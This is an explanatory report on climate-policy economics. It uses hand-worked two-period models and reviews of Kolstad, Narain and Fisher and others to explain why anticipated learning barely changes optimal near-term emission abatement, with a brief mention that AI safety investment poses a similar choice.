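# Why anticipated learning about climate barely changes optimal near-term abatement, and whether the same holds for AI

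## What it means for future learning to change a decision today

Governments have to decide how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions before anyone knows how much harm those emissions will do. They should learn more over the coming decades and can then change policy. Since the early 1990s, economists have built models to find out whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to do less or more *abatement* now, meaning cutting emissions below what they would otherwise be. Expecting better information may be a reason to put off heavy spending, but gas emitted in the meantime will still be in the atmosphere when that information arrives, which may be a reason to abate more now. In most of the models, neither consideration outweighs the other by much, so the best initial level of abatement is nearly the same whether or not better information is expected. People deciding how much to invest in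 the safety of artificial intelligence, and how fast to deploy it, face a similar choice, though it is far from obvious that the same result holds.

### Emissions, damages and what there is to learn

Carbon dioxide is a *stock pollutant*: its harm depends on how much has accumulated in the air, and not on how much factories and cars emit this year. Noise is the opposite case, since it stops doing harm when the source falls silent. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, writes the accumulation in its simplest form as

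dM/dt = βE − δM

where M is the stock, E is the flow of emissions, β converts emissions into units of the stock, and δ is the rate at which the stock dissipates. Under constant emissions the stock climbs until dissipation balances the inflow, at M = βE/δ. If emissions stop altogether, the stock only shrinks at the rate δ. Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 1% a year. Half of the stock is then still in the air some seventy years after the last chimney goes cold. Real carbon dioxide has no single rate of decay, but the lesson holds: this year's emissions help to fix the concentrations that people will live with for a long time.

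Abatement costs money, for example when firms replace working machines with more fuel-efficient ones or builders insulate new homes. Climate damages are the losses from climate change, such as land lost to the sea and failed harvests. An *integrated assessment model* is a numerical model of the economy, emissions, climate and climate damages, which a modeller can use to search for the policy that best balances abatement costs against damages. Roughly, that policy cuts emissions until avoiding the last tonne costs as much as the harm it would have done. In a numerical illustration from *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, the publisher KeAi's notice of a modelling paper, the best policy cuts emissions by about 51%. Abatement then costs 0.80% of output, and climate damage comes to 1.46%.

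Much of this balance depends on quantities that nobody knows well. The most famous is climate sensitivity, the average surface warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, compared some twenty published estimates of its probability distribution. In all of them, values below 1 °C were very unlikely, and most put much of the probability between 2 and 4.5 °C, but they differed widely on the chance of very high values. Even if we knew climate sensitivity, we still wouldn't know how farmers, coastal towns and refugees would respond to the warming, and therefore what it would cost.

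There is a lot to learn, but we may not learn it soon. Heal and Millner thought a large reduction in the scientific uncertainty was unlikely in the near future, and Pindyck saw little sign that the uncertainty about social costs was resolving at all. The models assume that information will arrive and calculate what follows.

### Solving a decision from its end

The standard model has two periods. A decision-maker makes a first choice, x₁, may then learn about some unknown quantity θ, and then makes a second choice, x₂. *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (Golub, Narita and Schmidt, 2013), a review of the field, reasonably defends this seemingly artificial single moment of learning on the grounds that climate policy moves slowly. The Kyoto Protocol took five years to negotiate and the consensus on a 2 °C limit took fifteen, so governments may well revise a policy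 that runs to 2030 or 2050 only once or twice.

We solve such a problem backward, starting with the second period. For a given first choice, we find the best second choice after each piece of news that might come, then average the resulting benefits, weighted by the probability of each piece of news. Adding the first-period benefits to this average gives the value of that first choice. We repeat this for every possible first choice and pick the one with the highest value. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) uses the same procedure for a pollution problem with three periods.

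Write B₁ and B₂ for the net benefits of the two periods, and E for an expected value. The first choice is then worth

without learning: B₁(x₁) + max over x₂ of E[B₂(x₁, x₂, θ)]

with learning: B₁(x₁) + E[max over x₂ of B₂(x₁, x₂, θ)]

Only the order of "max" and "E" differs. Without learning, one second choice has to serve for every value that θ might take. With learning, the second choice comes after the news and can fit it. (The second line supposes that the news settles θ completely. If it settles θ only in part, the decision-maker maximises over revised probabilities.)

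*Anticipated learning* is information that a decision-maker expects to receive before a later decision and takes into account in today's. The classic argument about it concerns land and comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) later reduced the argument to its simplest form. A decision-maker chooses whether to preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The future benefits are uncertain until the start of the second period.

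As an invented example, suppose developing the land immediately brings 10 more in the first period than preserving it. In the second period, developed land is worth 60, while preserved land will turn out to be worth either 100 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 55.

If nothing more will be learned about the land's value before the second period, preserving it now means developing it later, since 60 is more than 55, for a total of 60. Developing it now yields 10 + 60 = 70, so development is better. But if the true value of the preserved land will be known before the second period, a decision-maker who has preserved it can keep it if it is worth 100 and develop it if it is worth 10. This yields ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 on average. Developing now still yields 70, so preservation is better, even though the land's possible values and their odds have not changed.

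The news raises the value of preservation from 60 to 80, and Arrow and Fisher called this extra 20 quasi-option value. It is never negative, as Fisher proves using Jensen's inequality, because a person who receives news can ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The argument doesn't require risk aversion, since the sums above are plain averages. Only preservation gains from the news, because an owner who has already built on the land can't use the news to change that decision.

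Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forest. A planner who replaces the unknown benefits with their averages will take the irreversible step too often. The general claim that expected learning should make us do less of whatever we cannot undo became known as the *irreversibility effect*. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, also define it for choices of degree. The effect holds if better information does not move the best first choice further from the one that leaves the most freedom later.

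Arrow and Fisher, as well as Henry, established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for linear benefits. Emissions can be cut by any amount and climate damages are not linear, so the result does not automatically apply to climate policy. A later theorem by Larry Epstein shows that the prospect of learning can either raise or lower the optimal level of abatement today.

### Four cases and three differences

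A claim such as "uncertainty justifies stronger climate policy" can mean several things. Golub and colleagues separate them by comparing four cases.

With *known parameters*, the modeller treats each unknown as if it were certain to equal its expected value. With *uncertainty and no learning*, the unknowns can take many values and nobody ever finds out which are right. With *learning that is not anticipated*, the decision-maker does not expect the news, so early decisions are the same as without learning and only later ones change. Fisher and Hanemann describe such a decision-maker, who uses each new piece of information as it comes but always assumes there will be no more. With *anticipated learning*, the decision-maker knows from the start that news will come, and may act differently even before it does.

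We can apply all four to the land example and to a variant in which early development loses 5 instead of gaining 10, perhaps because there is no access road yet. Each entry gives the best first-period choice and the expected total.

| Case | Early development gains 10 | Early development loses 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Known parameters | develop, 70 | preserve, 60 |
| Uncertainty, no learning | develop, 70 | preserve, 60 |
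| Learning, not anticipated | develop, 70 | preserve, 80 |
| Anticipated learning | preserve, 80 | preserve, 80 |

The *effect of uncertainty* is the change from the case with known parameters to the case with uncertainty but no learning. Here it is zero, because the totals depend only on the average worth of the preserved land. It can be nonzero in climate models, because if damages rise ever more steeply with warming, a spread of possible temperatures does more harm on average than the average temperature would. According to Golub and colleagues, the effect is also small in most models of the type discussed here, though in one by William Pizer (1999) it justified emission cuts roughly 30% stricter.

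The *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to fit later decisions to what one learns. In the table, it is the total with anticipated learning minus the total with no learning, which is 10 in the left column and 20 in the right. Golub and colleagues divide it into the gain from responding to the news and the gain from having prepared for it. Preparation accounts for all of the gain in the left column, where a surprised developer gains nothing by responding to the news, and none of the gain in the right column.

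The *learning effect* is the difference between the best first-period choice when learning is expected and the best one when it is not. On the left, expected learning changes the best choice from development to preservation. It does not change the best choice on the right, even though the information is worth twice as much there.

People who argue about waiting for better climate science often confuse the value of information with the learning effect. The value of information about climate is large. Golub and colleagues report estimates by Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg of about $150 billion for resolving uncertainty about climate sensitivity immediately and completely, and about $100 billion for resolving uncertainty about damages. Gjerde and colleagues estimate that knowing about possible climate catastrophes is worth almost $600 billion. These figures are a good reason to fund research,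 but they don't determine whether anyone should abate more or less in the meantime, which depends only on the learning effect.

### Two irreversibilities that pull apart

Climate policy may resemble the tract of land. Fisher and Hanemann argued that pollution does, except that the irreversible step is failing to act. If we control pollution now and then learn that the ecosystem was never close to lasting damage, we can go back to polluting. But controlling pollution after the damage sets in would not undo it.

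For the climate, the corresponding feature is *emissions irreversibility*, meaning that nobody can withdraw past emissions. The term covers two conditions: the stock of emissions decays slowly (the small δ in Pindyck's equation), and later emissions cannot fall below zero, so a society that regrets its stock can only stop adding to it. A cheap way of removing carbon dioxide from the air would lift the second condition but not the first. Under either condition, the irreversibility effect would lead us to abate more while we wait to learn more.

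*Sunk abatement capital* is money spent on emission-cutting equipment that nobody can recover if damages prove small, even by going back to polluting. By the logic of the land example, we should spend less on such equipment while we wait to learn more, and so abate less. According to Pindyck, sunk costs make ordinary cost-benefit analysis too favourable to early action, because it leaves out what society gives up by not waiting, while lasting damage makes it too unfavourable.

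Either pull can be strong. In Pindyck's simplest model, the policy ends all emissions permanently at an entirely sunk cost, while the harm from each unit of the stock varies randomly over time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a level of harm at which to adopt the policy. The option to wait multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the harm becomes more volatile. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the harm and a volatility of 20% a year (values chosen here for easy arithmetic), γ equals 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice what the ordinary test requires. The persistence of emissions does little to offset the case for waiting in this model, because when harm is proportional to the stock, past emissions don't change the gain from cutting emissions later.

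Golub and colleagues give an example of the opposite, based on earlier work by Anda, Golub and Strukova. A strict climate target costs $35 trillion up to 2050. In that year the world learns whether climate sensitivity is 4.3, 3.0 or 2.2 °C, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Keeping the target from then on is worth $123 trillion, $24 trillion or minus $45 trillion, respectively, so a permanent commitment loses $3.5 trillion on average. If the world can instead switch in 2050 to a looser target with a net worth of zero, it avoids the $45 trillion loss, though it can't recover the $35 trillion, and adopting the strict target gains $7.75 trillion on average. The strict target is then worth adopting now as an interim measure, even though a permanent commitment is not worthwhile. This result depends on the assumption that a world that emits freely until 2050 can no longer choose the strict target.

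Sunk costs can double the threshold for acting, while lasting emissions can make an otherwise losing policy worthwhile. When both are present, we can use Fisher and Hanemann's analysis to compare the value of later information if we control pollution now with its value if we do not. Expected learning strengthens the case for control if the first value is larger and weakens it if the second is larger. In the land example, one of the values was zero, so it was clear which was larger. In climate policy neither is zero, because heavy abatement can be partly relaxed later and light abatement can be partly tightened. If the two values are about equal, expected learning will hardly change how much we should abate now, however valuable the information is.

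Golub and colleagues write that the two main irreversibilities of the climate problem "counteract each other", and that as a result most studies that weigh abatement costs against damages find that anticipated learning has only a small effect on the best level of emissions. They cite Ulph and Ulph (1997), Webster (2000), Webster and colleagues (2008), O'Neill and Sanderson (2008) and Lorenz and colleagues (2012). But they note that the effect can be substantial where the climate has an irreversible threshold of unknown severity, and that it is strong in many studies that replace damages with a fixed climate target. There, expecting to learn generally lowers the best level of emissions now. Golub and colleagues distrust the fixed-target results because those studies assume the world must meet the target with certainty, whatever it learns.

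The five studies support the finding that the learning effect is usually small, but the review gives no separate calculation to show that this is because the irreversibilities cancel. The effect would be just as small if both irreversibilities were weak in these models, or if today's emissions had little effect on what is worth doing tomorrow. Golub and colleagues suspect that a crude representation of uncertainty partly explains why uncertainty has a small effect in this literature, and the same crudeness could shrink the learning effect.

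If two strong pulls cancel, removing one from a model should make the learning effect grow in the direction of the other, whereas if both are weak, removing one should change very little. We can use the models of Kolstad, Fisher and Narain, Ulph and Ulph, and Webster to test which explanation fits.

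## A worked example in which the two irreversibilities cancel

The model below, which can be solved by hand, shows what happens when two strong opposing effects cancel and how that differs from having no effects at all. It is an illustration made for this report, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

A society chooses abatement a₁ in the first period and a₂ in the second. In each period, abating by a costs a²/2 and brings a benefit of θa. The marginal cost of abatement is therefore a, which rises as the society abates more. The benefit per unit, θ, is the same in both periods but unknown at the start. It is equally likely to be 0, if climate change is harmless, or 0.8, so its average is 0.4. Before the second period, the society either learns the true value of θ or learns nothing.

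The solution comes from a *first-order condition*, which sets the benefit of slightly more abatement equal to its cost.

### Free adjustment

Suppose that the society can set a₂ at any level, whatever it did before. Without learning, it faces the same problem twice. One more unit brings 0.4 on average and costs a, so the conditions are

0.4 − a₁ = 0 and 0.4 − a₂ = 0

and the society abates by 0.40 in both periods. Each period is worth 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.4²/2 = 0.08, for a total of 0.16.

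With learning, the second condition becomes θ − a₂ = 0. The society stops abating if θ is 0 and abates by 0.8 if θ is 0.8. The second period is worth either 0 or 0.32, for an average of 0.16, so the total rises from 0.16 to 0.24. The value of information is therefore 0.08, half of the total without learning.

But the first choice does not change. Since a₁ does not appear in the second-period sums, its condition is still 0.4 − a₁ = 0, and the learning effect is zero. Webster proved in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy* (2000) that the effect is zero whenever today's choice does not change tomorrow's marginal costs.

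### One limit at a time

Now suppose that abatement cannot fall by more than 0.2 between the periods. This limit represents sunk abatement capital. Without learning, the limit makes no difference, because the society wants 0.40 in both periods anyway. With learning, it would like to stop abating if θ is 0, but it can only go down to a₁ − 0.2. Each extra unit of abatement today then leads to an extra unit of useless abatement later, at a marginal cost of a₁ − 0.2. This happens with probability ½, so the condition for the first choice is

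0.4 − a₁ − ½(a₁ − 0.2) = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33

Expecting to learn more lowers initial abatement by a sixth. How much it falls depends on how harmless climate change may prove to be. The higher value of θ matters only through its effect on the average, because a society that gets bad news can raise abatement as much as it likes.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, found the same pattern in an all-or-nothing choice and called it a "good news principle". In the example, a policy that ends all emissions costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each ton of the accumulated pollutant causes $20 of harm a year, and after ten years this figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours adopting the policy at once, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years and adopting it only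 if the figure is $30 is worth $87 million more. If the two possible figures are $0 and $40, which have the same average, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million. The whole increase comes from the case in which the pollutant proves harmless and the $2 billion is never spent.

Pindyck also tried a slower rate of decay, 1% a year instead of 2%. With the original figures of $10 and $30, adopting the policy immediately is then better than waiting by $162 million. But slower decay also doubles the policy's ordinary net benefit, to $1 billion, so the reversal doesn't by itself show that emissions irreversibility outweighs sunk costs.

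For a cleaner comparison, we can return to the small model and replace the downward limit with an upward one, so that abatement can fall freely but cannot rise by more than 0.2. This limit stands in for emissions irreversibility, because a society that abates too little at first cannot fully make up for it later. The stand-in is crude because the model has no stock of gas, and a real stock could also change how much harm the next tonne does.

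With this limit, good news causes no difficulty. If θ is 0.8, the society wants to abate by 0.8 but can only reach a₁ + 0.2. An extra unit of abatement today allows an extra unit then, with a net gain of 0.8 − (a₁ + 0.2). The condition is

0.4 − a₁ + ½(0.8 − (a₁ + 0.2)) = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.7/1.5 ≈ 0.47

Expected learning now raises the first step by a sixth. Without learning, the best first step is still 0.40.

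### Both limits together

With both limits in place, the first-order condition contains both extra terms:

0.4 − a₁ − ½(a₁ − 0.2) + ½(0.8 − (a₁ + 0.2)) = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.8/2 = 0.40

At a₁ = 0.40, the risk of being stuck with useless abatement lowers the value of the last unit by 0.1, and the risk of being unable to catch up raises it by 0.1. Neither effect is small, since each equals a quarter of the unit's immediate benefit, but they cancel, so the learning effect is zero.

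Information is still worth 0.06. After the news, the society moves to 0.2 or 0.6, and the second period is worth either −0.02 or 0.30. The average is 0.14, compared with 0.08 without learning.

Tightening both limits by the same amount reduces this value but never changes the first step.

| Largest change allowed, up or down | Best first step | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0.40 | 0.08 |
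| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the last row, the society must repeat its first choice whatever it learns. Being cautious today therefore can't keep its options open, even though complete irreversibility might seem the strongest reason for caution.

Economists who study business investment know this result well. The published model closest to the small model is in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995). In it, a firm buys capital in the first period and then learns how profitable it is. The firm may later sell some, perhaps at a loss, or buy more, perhaps at a higher price. The chance to sell later makes the firm more willing to invest now, and the chance to buy later makes it less willing. If the firm can do neither, the ordinary calculation of expected returns gives the right answer.

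Dixit and Pindyck (1997) conclude in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* that irreversibility alone does not make waiting worthwhile. A firm gains by waiting only if it can still invest later. Irreversibility matters because it removes the chance to sell, which would otherwise encourage the firm to invest now. In their model with wholly sunk investment, uncertainty raises the return a firm should require before investing, but the faster the cost of investing later rises, the closer this extra required return gets to zero. The usual advice to delay sunk investments therefore depends on the firm still being able to invest later.

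### Uneven odds and uneven limits

The cancellation above looks less impressive once we see how much symmetry went into it. When both limits bind, the first-order condition simplifies to

a₁ + E[a₂] = 0.8

so abatement must average 0.40 across the two periods. If the society expects to cut back on average after the news, it should start above 0.40, and if it expects to increase, it should start below. Write p for the probability of good news, d for the downward limit and u for the upward limit. Then

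a₁ = 0.4 + ½[pd − (1 − p)u]

With even odds and equal limits, the bracket is zero. Suppose instead that climate change is harmless with probability 0.8 and very harmful, with θ = 2, with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.4, so the best first step without learning is still 0.40. With both limits at 0.2, the condition with learning is

0.4 − a₁ − 0.8(a₁ − 0.2) + 0.2(2 − (a₁ + 0.2)) = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.92/2 = 0.46

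The prospect of learning makes the society abate more now, even though it will probably cut back on abatement later. In the bad outcome, which has a one-in-five chance, the society would have so much less abatement than it wants that an extra unit would be worth 1.34. This risk outweighs the more likely but smaller waste from abating too much.

Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, obtained a similar pattern in a much larger model. In their model, society learns late how much carbon it can still emit under a temperature target, and it pays extra to change its capital quickly. The cheapest policy brings investment forward because there is a small chance of a very high carbon price later. But they compare this policy with the best one under certainty, so their result combines the effects of uncertainty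 and learning, and we can't determine the size of either from it.

Uneven limits also break the balance. Go back to even odds and θ of 0 or 0.8, but let abatement fall by up to 0.3 and rise by only 0.1. The condition is

0.4 − a₁ − ½(a₁ − 0.3) + ½(0.8 − (a₁ + 0.1)) = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.9/2 = 0.45

There is no obvious reason why the real limits should match. Campiglio, Dietz and Venmans (2026), in *Optimal climate policy as if the transition matters*, used past building booms to estimate how fast clean energy can expand. The stock of energy equipment grew by 10–12% a year at the peak of the 1980s nuclear programme, China's power expansion of the late 2000s and the American gas-turbine boom of the early 2000s. In their model, the limit on how fast clean capital can expand slows the transition far more than the cost of scrapping fossil-fuel plants does, which points to a tight upward limit.

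But the downward limit concerns clean equipment that a society would regret having built, so the low cost of scrapping a coal plant doesn't loosen it. In Campiglio and colleagues' model, capital wears out at 4% a year, so a society that stopped replacing its wind farms would still have about half of them seventeen years later. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes in a seminar abstract that the economic irreversibility, from sunk costs and political inflexibility, often has a larger effect than the environmental one. If so, the imbalance would usually favour less abatement now, the opposite of the last example.

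### Limits that money can overcome

The limits so far have been absolute, but in practice a society can often change course faster by paying more, as the firm in Abel and colleagues' model does. This option can reverse the effect of uneven odds.

Suppose that the society can change its abatement by any amount but pays 0.1 for each unit of change, up or down. Take the uneven odds again, with θ = 2 at a probability of 0.2 and θ = 0 otherwise. An extra unit of abatement today will cost 0.1 to undo if the news is good, and will save 0.1 if the news is bad. The condition is

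0.4 − a₁ − 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.34

Expected learning now lowers the first step by 0.06, whereas it raised it by 0.06 under absolute limits. The society can now avoid the bad outcome by paying a fixed price per unit, so the severity of that outcome no longer gives it a special reason to prepare. It matters instead how likely the society is to have to pay for each kind of change. Abel and colleagues' equations use the same weighting by probability. If a firm has an 80% chance of selling capital later and a 20% chance of buying more, a resale price lower by one dollar discourages investment as much as a future purchase price higher by four dollars encourages it.

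If the cost of adjusting instead rises with the square of the change, at the same rate in both directions, the best first step is exactly 0.40, whatever the odds. The marginal cost of adjusting is then proportional to the gap between θ and a₁, and these gaps average to zero at a₁ = 0.4. Modellers often use quadratic costs because they make models easy to solve. A model that combines them with the quadratic abatement costs and linear benefits used here will show no learning effect, because these assumptions make the two irreversibilities cancel.

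With absolute limits, the two irreversibilities cancel exactly only if the odds and the limits are both balanced, or if an imbalance in one happens to offset an imbalance in the other. For example, if good news has a probability of 0.8, the first step returns to 0.40 when abatement can fall by 0.05 and rise by 0.2. Free adjustment also gives 0.40, but because the first choice doesn't affect the second. Removing one irreversibility distinguishes the two cases, since it moves the first step to 0.33 or 0.47 in the balanced model but leaves it at 0.40 with free adjustment.

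## Kolstad, Fisher and Narain: sunk abatement capital against lasting emissions

In the small model, we chose how far abatement could rise or fall after the news. Charles Kolstad, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, instead tied these limits to how long abatement equipment lasts and how fast the gas decays. He published a theory and a numerical model in 1996, and several economists later built their own models in reply.

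### How much news it takes

Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) compares sunk abatement capital with lasting emissions in a two-period model of a stock pollutant. Society chooses its emissions and investment in each period, and learns something about the damage between the two periods.

When the society makes its later choice, it cannot cut emissions below zero or shed abatement equipment faster than the equipment wears out. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, point out that old equipment therefore limits how high later emissions can be in Kolstad's model. They doubt that real economies face such a limit, since a firm with a cleaner plant can still emit more by producing more.

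Neither limit matters unless the society would want to cross it. To see when it would, we can add wear to the small model by assuming that a fraction k of the equipment wears out between the periods, so abatement can fall no lower than (1 − k)a₁. We also let the news be only partly informative, with a strength λ that runs from 0 for no information to 1 for full knowledge. Good and bad news are equally likely. Good news lowers the expected benefit of a unit of abatement from 0.4 to 0.4(1 − λ), and bad news raises it to 0.4(1 + λ).

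After good news, a society that began at 0.40 wants to abate by 0.4(1 − λ). Wear alone will bring it down that far as long as

0.4(1 − λ) ≥ 0.4(1 − k), that is, λ ≤ k

In that case, expected learning leaves the first step at 0.40, even though the equipment is sunk. For example, with k = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the society wants to go down to 0.24 and could go down to 0.20. With full learning, it would want to stop abating altogether but could not. An extra unit of abatement today would then leave half a unit of useless abatement later, with probability ½, and the condition for the first choice becomes

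0.4 − a₁ − ½ × 0.5 × 0.5a₁ = 0, which gives a₁ = 0.4/1.125 ≈ 0.36

At the 4% annual wear rate that Campiglio and colleagues use, about a third of abatement equipment wears out in a decade. Sunk equipment is therefore a reason to abate less now only if a decade of research could cut the expected benefit of abatement by more than a third.

The zero floor on emissions works in much the same way. If the gas decays at 1% a year, about nine tenths of today's stock will remain after ten years even with no emissions. The floor matters only if bad news could make the society want less gas in the air than that.

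Kolstad's theory has the same structure. As *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2002) describes it, learning does not change the first choice if it is slow compared with the decay of the gas and the wear of the equipment. If learning is fast enough, both limits can matter. They have opposite effects on the first choice, and the net effect depends on the two rates and on the damages society expects. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), a working paper from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, gives a similar condition for emissions in a model with gradual learning. In that model, climate irreversibility strengthens the case for early action only if there is some chance of reaching the constraint.

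Kolstad also separates the irreversibility effect from risk aversion. A risk-averse society may abate more because climate damage could be severe, even if it could undo every decision and expected no news. To isolate irreversibility, we have to hold the possible damages and the attitude to risk fixed, and compare the learning effect with and without the limits. Any learning effect that remains without the limits must have another cause. None remains in the small model, because the society cares only about averages and its first choice does not enter the later calculations, but some may remain if the society is risk-averse. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the irreversibility effect in Kolstad's theory depends on technical assumptions about the planner's utility function and on how learning resolves the uncertainty.

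### One weak force and one absent force

Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger, so the answer has to come from a numerical model. Kolstad's other 1996 paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, uses a stochastic growth model, which represents a growing economy subject to chance. Kolstad based it on DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's integrated assessment model. Society produces output, loses some of it to climate damage, and divides the rest between consumption, ordinary investment and abatement. The best plan maximizes the expected present value of utility. Society is uncertain how much damage warming does and learns about it gradually.

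Kolstad found no significant effect from the accumulation of greenhouse gases and only a small one from sunk abatement capital, so expected learning favours slightly less abatement now. According to Pommeret and Prieur, the accumulation of gas has no effect because the floor of zero emissions never binds for the values Kolstad chose. If damages prove serious, the society in the model emits less than it had planned, but its emissions stay above zero, as expected in a model that weighs costs against damages. The best policy in the KeAi example cut emissions by about 51%, and the floor matters only when the cut reaches 100%.

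The learning effect is small because the irreversibility of abatement capital has only a weak influence on the best first step and the irreversibility of emissions has none, not because two strong forces cancel. Removing the zero floor from Kolstad's growth model would leave the best first step unchanged, and making the abatement capital reversible would remove only a small effect.

Lasting emissions do matter in some models, however. In an earlier three-period model from 1992, Kolstad assumed that the pollutant never decays. When adopting a policy involved no sunk cost, faster learning lowered optimal first-period emissions, as Arrow and Fisher's argument would suggest. The absence of this effect in the later model therefore depends on its particular numbers and assumptions.

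Kolstad suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may induce more flexibility. A power company that expects a carbon tax to last for decades may replace its coal boilers. If it expects the tax to end in five years, it may instead burn a cleaner fuel in its existing boilers or run its cleaner plants for more hours. These measures still cut emissions somewhat, and they leave the country with less equipment that it could come to regret. If damages prove serious, the government can renew the tax. This advice makes sense when sunk capital is the only irreversibility that matters. If there were a real chance of hitting the zero floor, the government would also have to worry that flexible measures cut emissions too little in the meantime.

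### Slow decay or a floor at zero

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (1999), Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher, the Fisher of the land argument, object to how Kolstad defines irreversibility for both abatement capital and emissions. They thought his result came partly from these definitions.

Narain and Fisher object that Kolstad defines emissions as irreversible if they can't be negative, regardless of how long the gas lasts. Under that definition, even a gas that disappeared within a year would count as irreversible if nobody could remove it sooner. Narain and Fisher therefore also require a decay rate close to zero. They cite an estimate that 13–18% of the carbon dioxide we emit will stay in the air for several thousand years, while the rest decays over centuries.

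Narain and Fisher argue that Kolstad's treatment of abatement capital confuses *sunk* with *durable*. They call capital sunk when the cost of turning it back into consumption, or into another useful kind of capital, is prohibitive. A machine that lasts fifty years is durable, but someone who buys it has nothing to regret if they can sell it next year at the full price.

The objection about capital seems right, since durability matters in Kolstad's model only because society can't get rid of equipment except by letting it wear out. But the slow-decay definition also makes it hard to isolate the effect of learning. A gas that stays in the air longer does more harm per tonne, which is a reason to emit less of it even if we already know everything about the damages. So when a modeller slows the decay and the optimal level of abatement rises, most of the rise may have nothing to do with expected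 information. Pindyck's example had the same problem, because slower decay doubled the ordinary net benefit of the policy.

A zero floor avoids this problem because it doesn't change how much harm a tonne does. But the floor will seem irrelevant in any model where society never wants to go below zero. Whether a modeller finds an effect on the emissions side depends largely on which of these definitions they choose.

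### A catastrophe that nobody can respond to

In Narain and Fisher's 1999 model, the society receives a fixed output R each year and divides it between consumption C and investment I in abatement capital K. Consumption causes emissions, g(C), and abatement capital prevents a fraction H(K) of them. The two stocks change according to

dK/dt = I − δ_K K

dM/dt = g(C)(1 − H(K)) − δ_M M

where δ_K is the rate at which capital wears out and δ_M is the rate at which the gas decays. The society can consume more than R only by converting old capital, so C ≤ R + φK. If φ is zero, the capital is completely sunk.

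There is also a chance p each year of a catastrophe that reduces utility to zero forever. In a steady state, where the stocks no longer change, one more unit of gas does total harm of

D / (r + δ_M + p)

where D is the harm it does in one year and r is the discount rate. The chance of catastrophe works like extra discounting, since a society that may not exist next century has less reason to care about the gas it will leave there. In their simulations, Narain and Fisher use a discount rate of 3% and compare decay rates of 10% and 5%. If we add, for illustration, a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, one more unit of gas does about 7 times its yearly harm at the faster rate of decay and about 11 times at the slower rate. The society responds to the slower rate by consuming less and investing more in abatement.

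Making the capital sunk, by contrast, has no effect on long-run investment. In a steady state with abatement capital, the society spends just enough each year to replace what wears out. It never wants to convert its equipment back into consumption, so the cost of conversion doesn't matter. In the simulations, convertibility also made no difference on the way to the steady state, unless the society started with a large stock of equipment.

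Narain and Fisher concluded from these results that the emissions side is stronger, but this depends heavily on the definitions. If emissions irreversibility means only that emissions cannot fall below zero, it has no effect in the steady state of the same model, because some emissions must continue to offset the decay. If sunk capital means durable capital, investment falls as capital becomes more durable, under a condition on how quickly the returns to capital diminish. Investment falls partly because durable equipment needs less replacement, which has little to do with fear of regret. Maintaining 100 units of equipment takes 10 new units a year if a tenth wears out annually, but only 5 if a twentieth does.

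Narain and Fisher then let the chance of catastrophe rise with the stock of gas. They call this *endogenous risk*, because the society's own choices affect the odds. Kolstad, as well as Ulph and Ulph, had treated the odds as fixed. The harm from one more unit of gas becomes

(D + p′(M)V) / (r + δ_M + p(M))

where p′(M) is the rise in the annual chance of catastrophe and V is the value of everything that the catastrophe would destroy. As an invented example, let V be 1,000 and let one more unit of gas do 0.1 of ordinary harm a year. If this unit also raises the annual chance of catastrophe by one hundredth of a percentage point, the extra risk costs another 0.1 a year, which doubles the harm. A very small change in the odds can therefore justify a lot of abatement if the possible loss is large enough.

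Endogenous risk can also favor less abatement. If slower decay makes a catastrophe much more likely, the p(M) in the denominator also rises, which reduces the weight on the future. Narain and Fisher remark that it may then be best to consume more today rather than wait for "a tomorrow that may never come". Their result that slow decay calls for more abatement holds only if slower decay does not raise the risk too steeply.

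However, we can't use the 1999 model to work out how expected learning affects abatement, because no one in it learns anything useful. Society finds out whether there is a catastrophe only when it happens, and after that no action makes any difference. Narain and Fisher point out that waiting for information therefore has no option value. They use "irreversibility effect" to mean the change in the best level of emissions when capital investment or the buildup of gas becomes harder to reverse, not the effect of learning.

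In *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, a revised version of the theory, Narain and Fisher (2000) add that the steady state is probably not the main concern for greenhouse gases. It may be far in the future, while governments have to decide how soon and how strictly to start controlling emissions.

### The same comparison with learning

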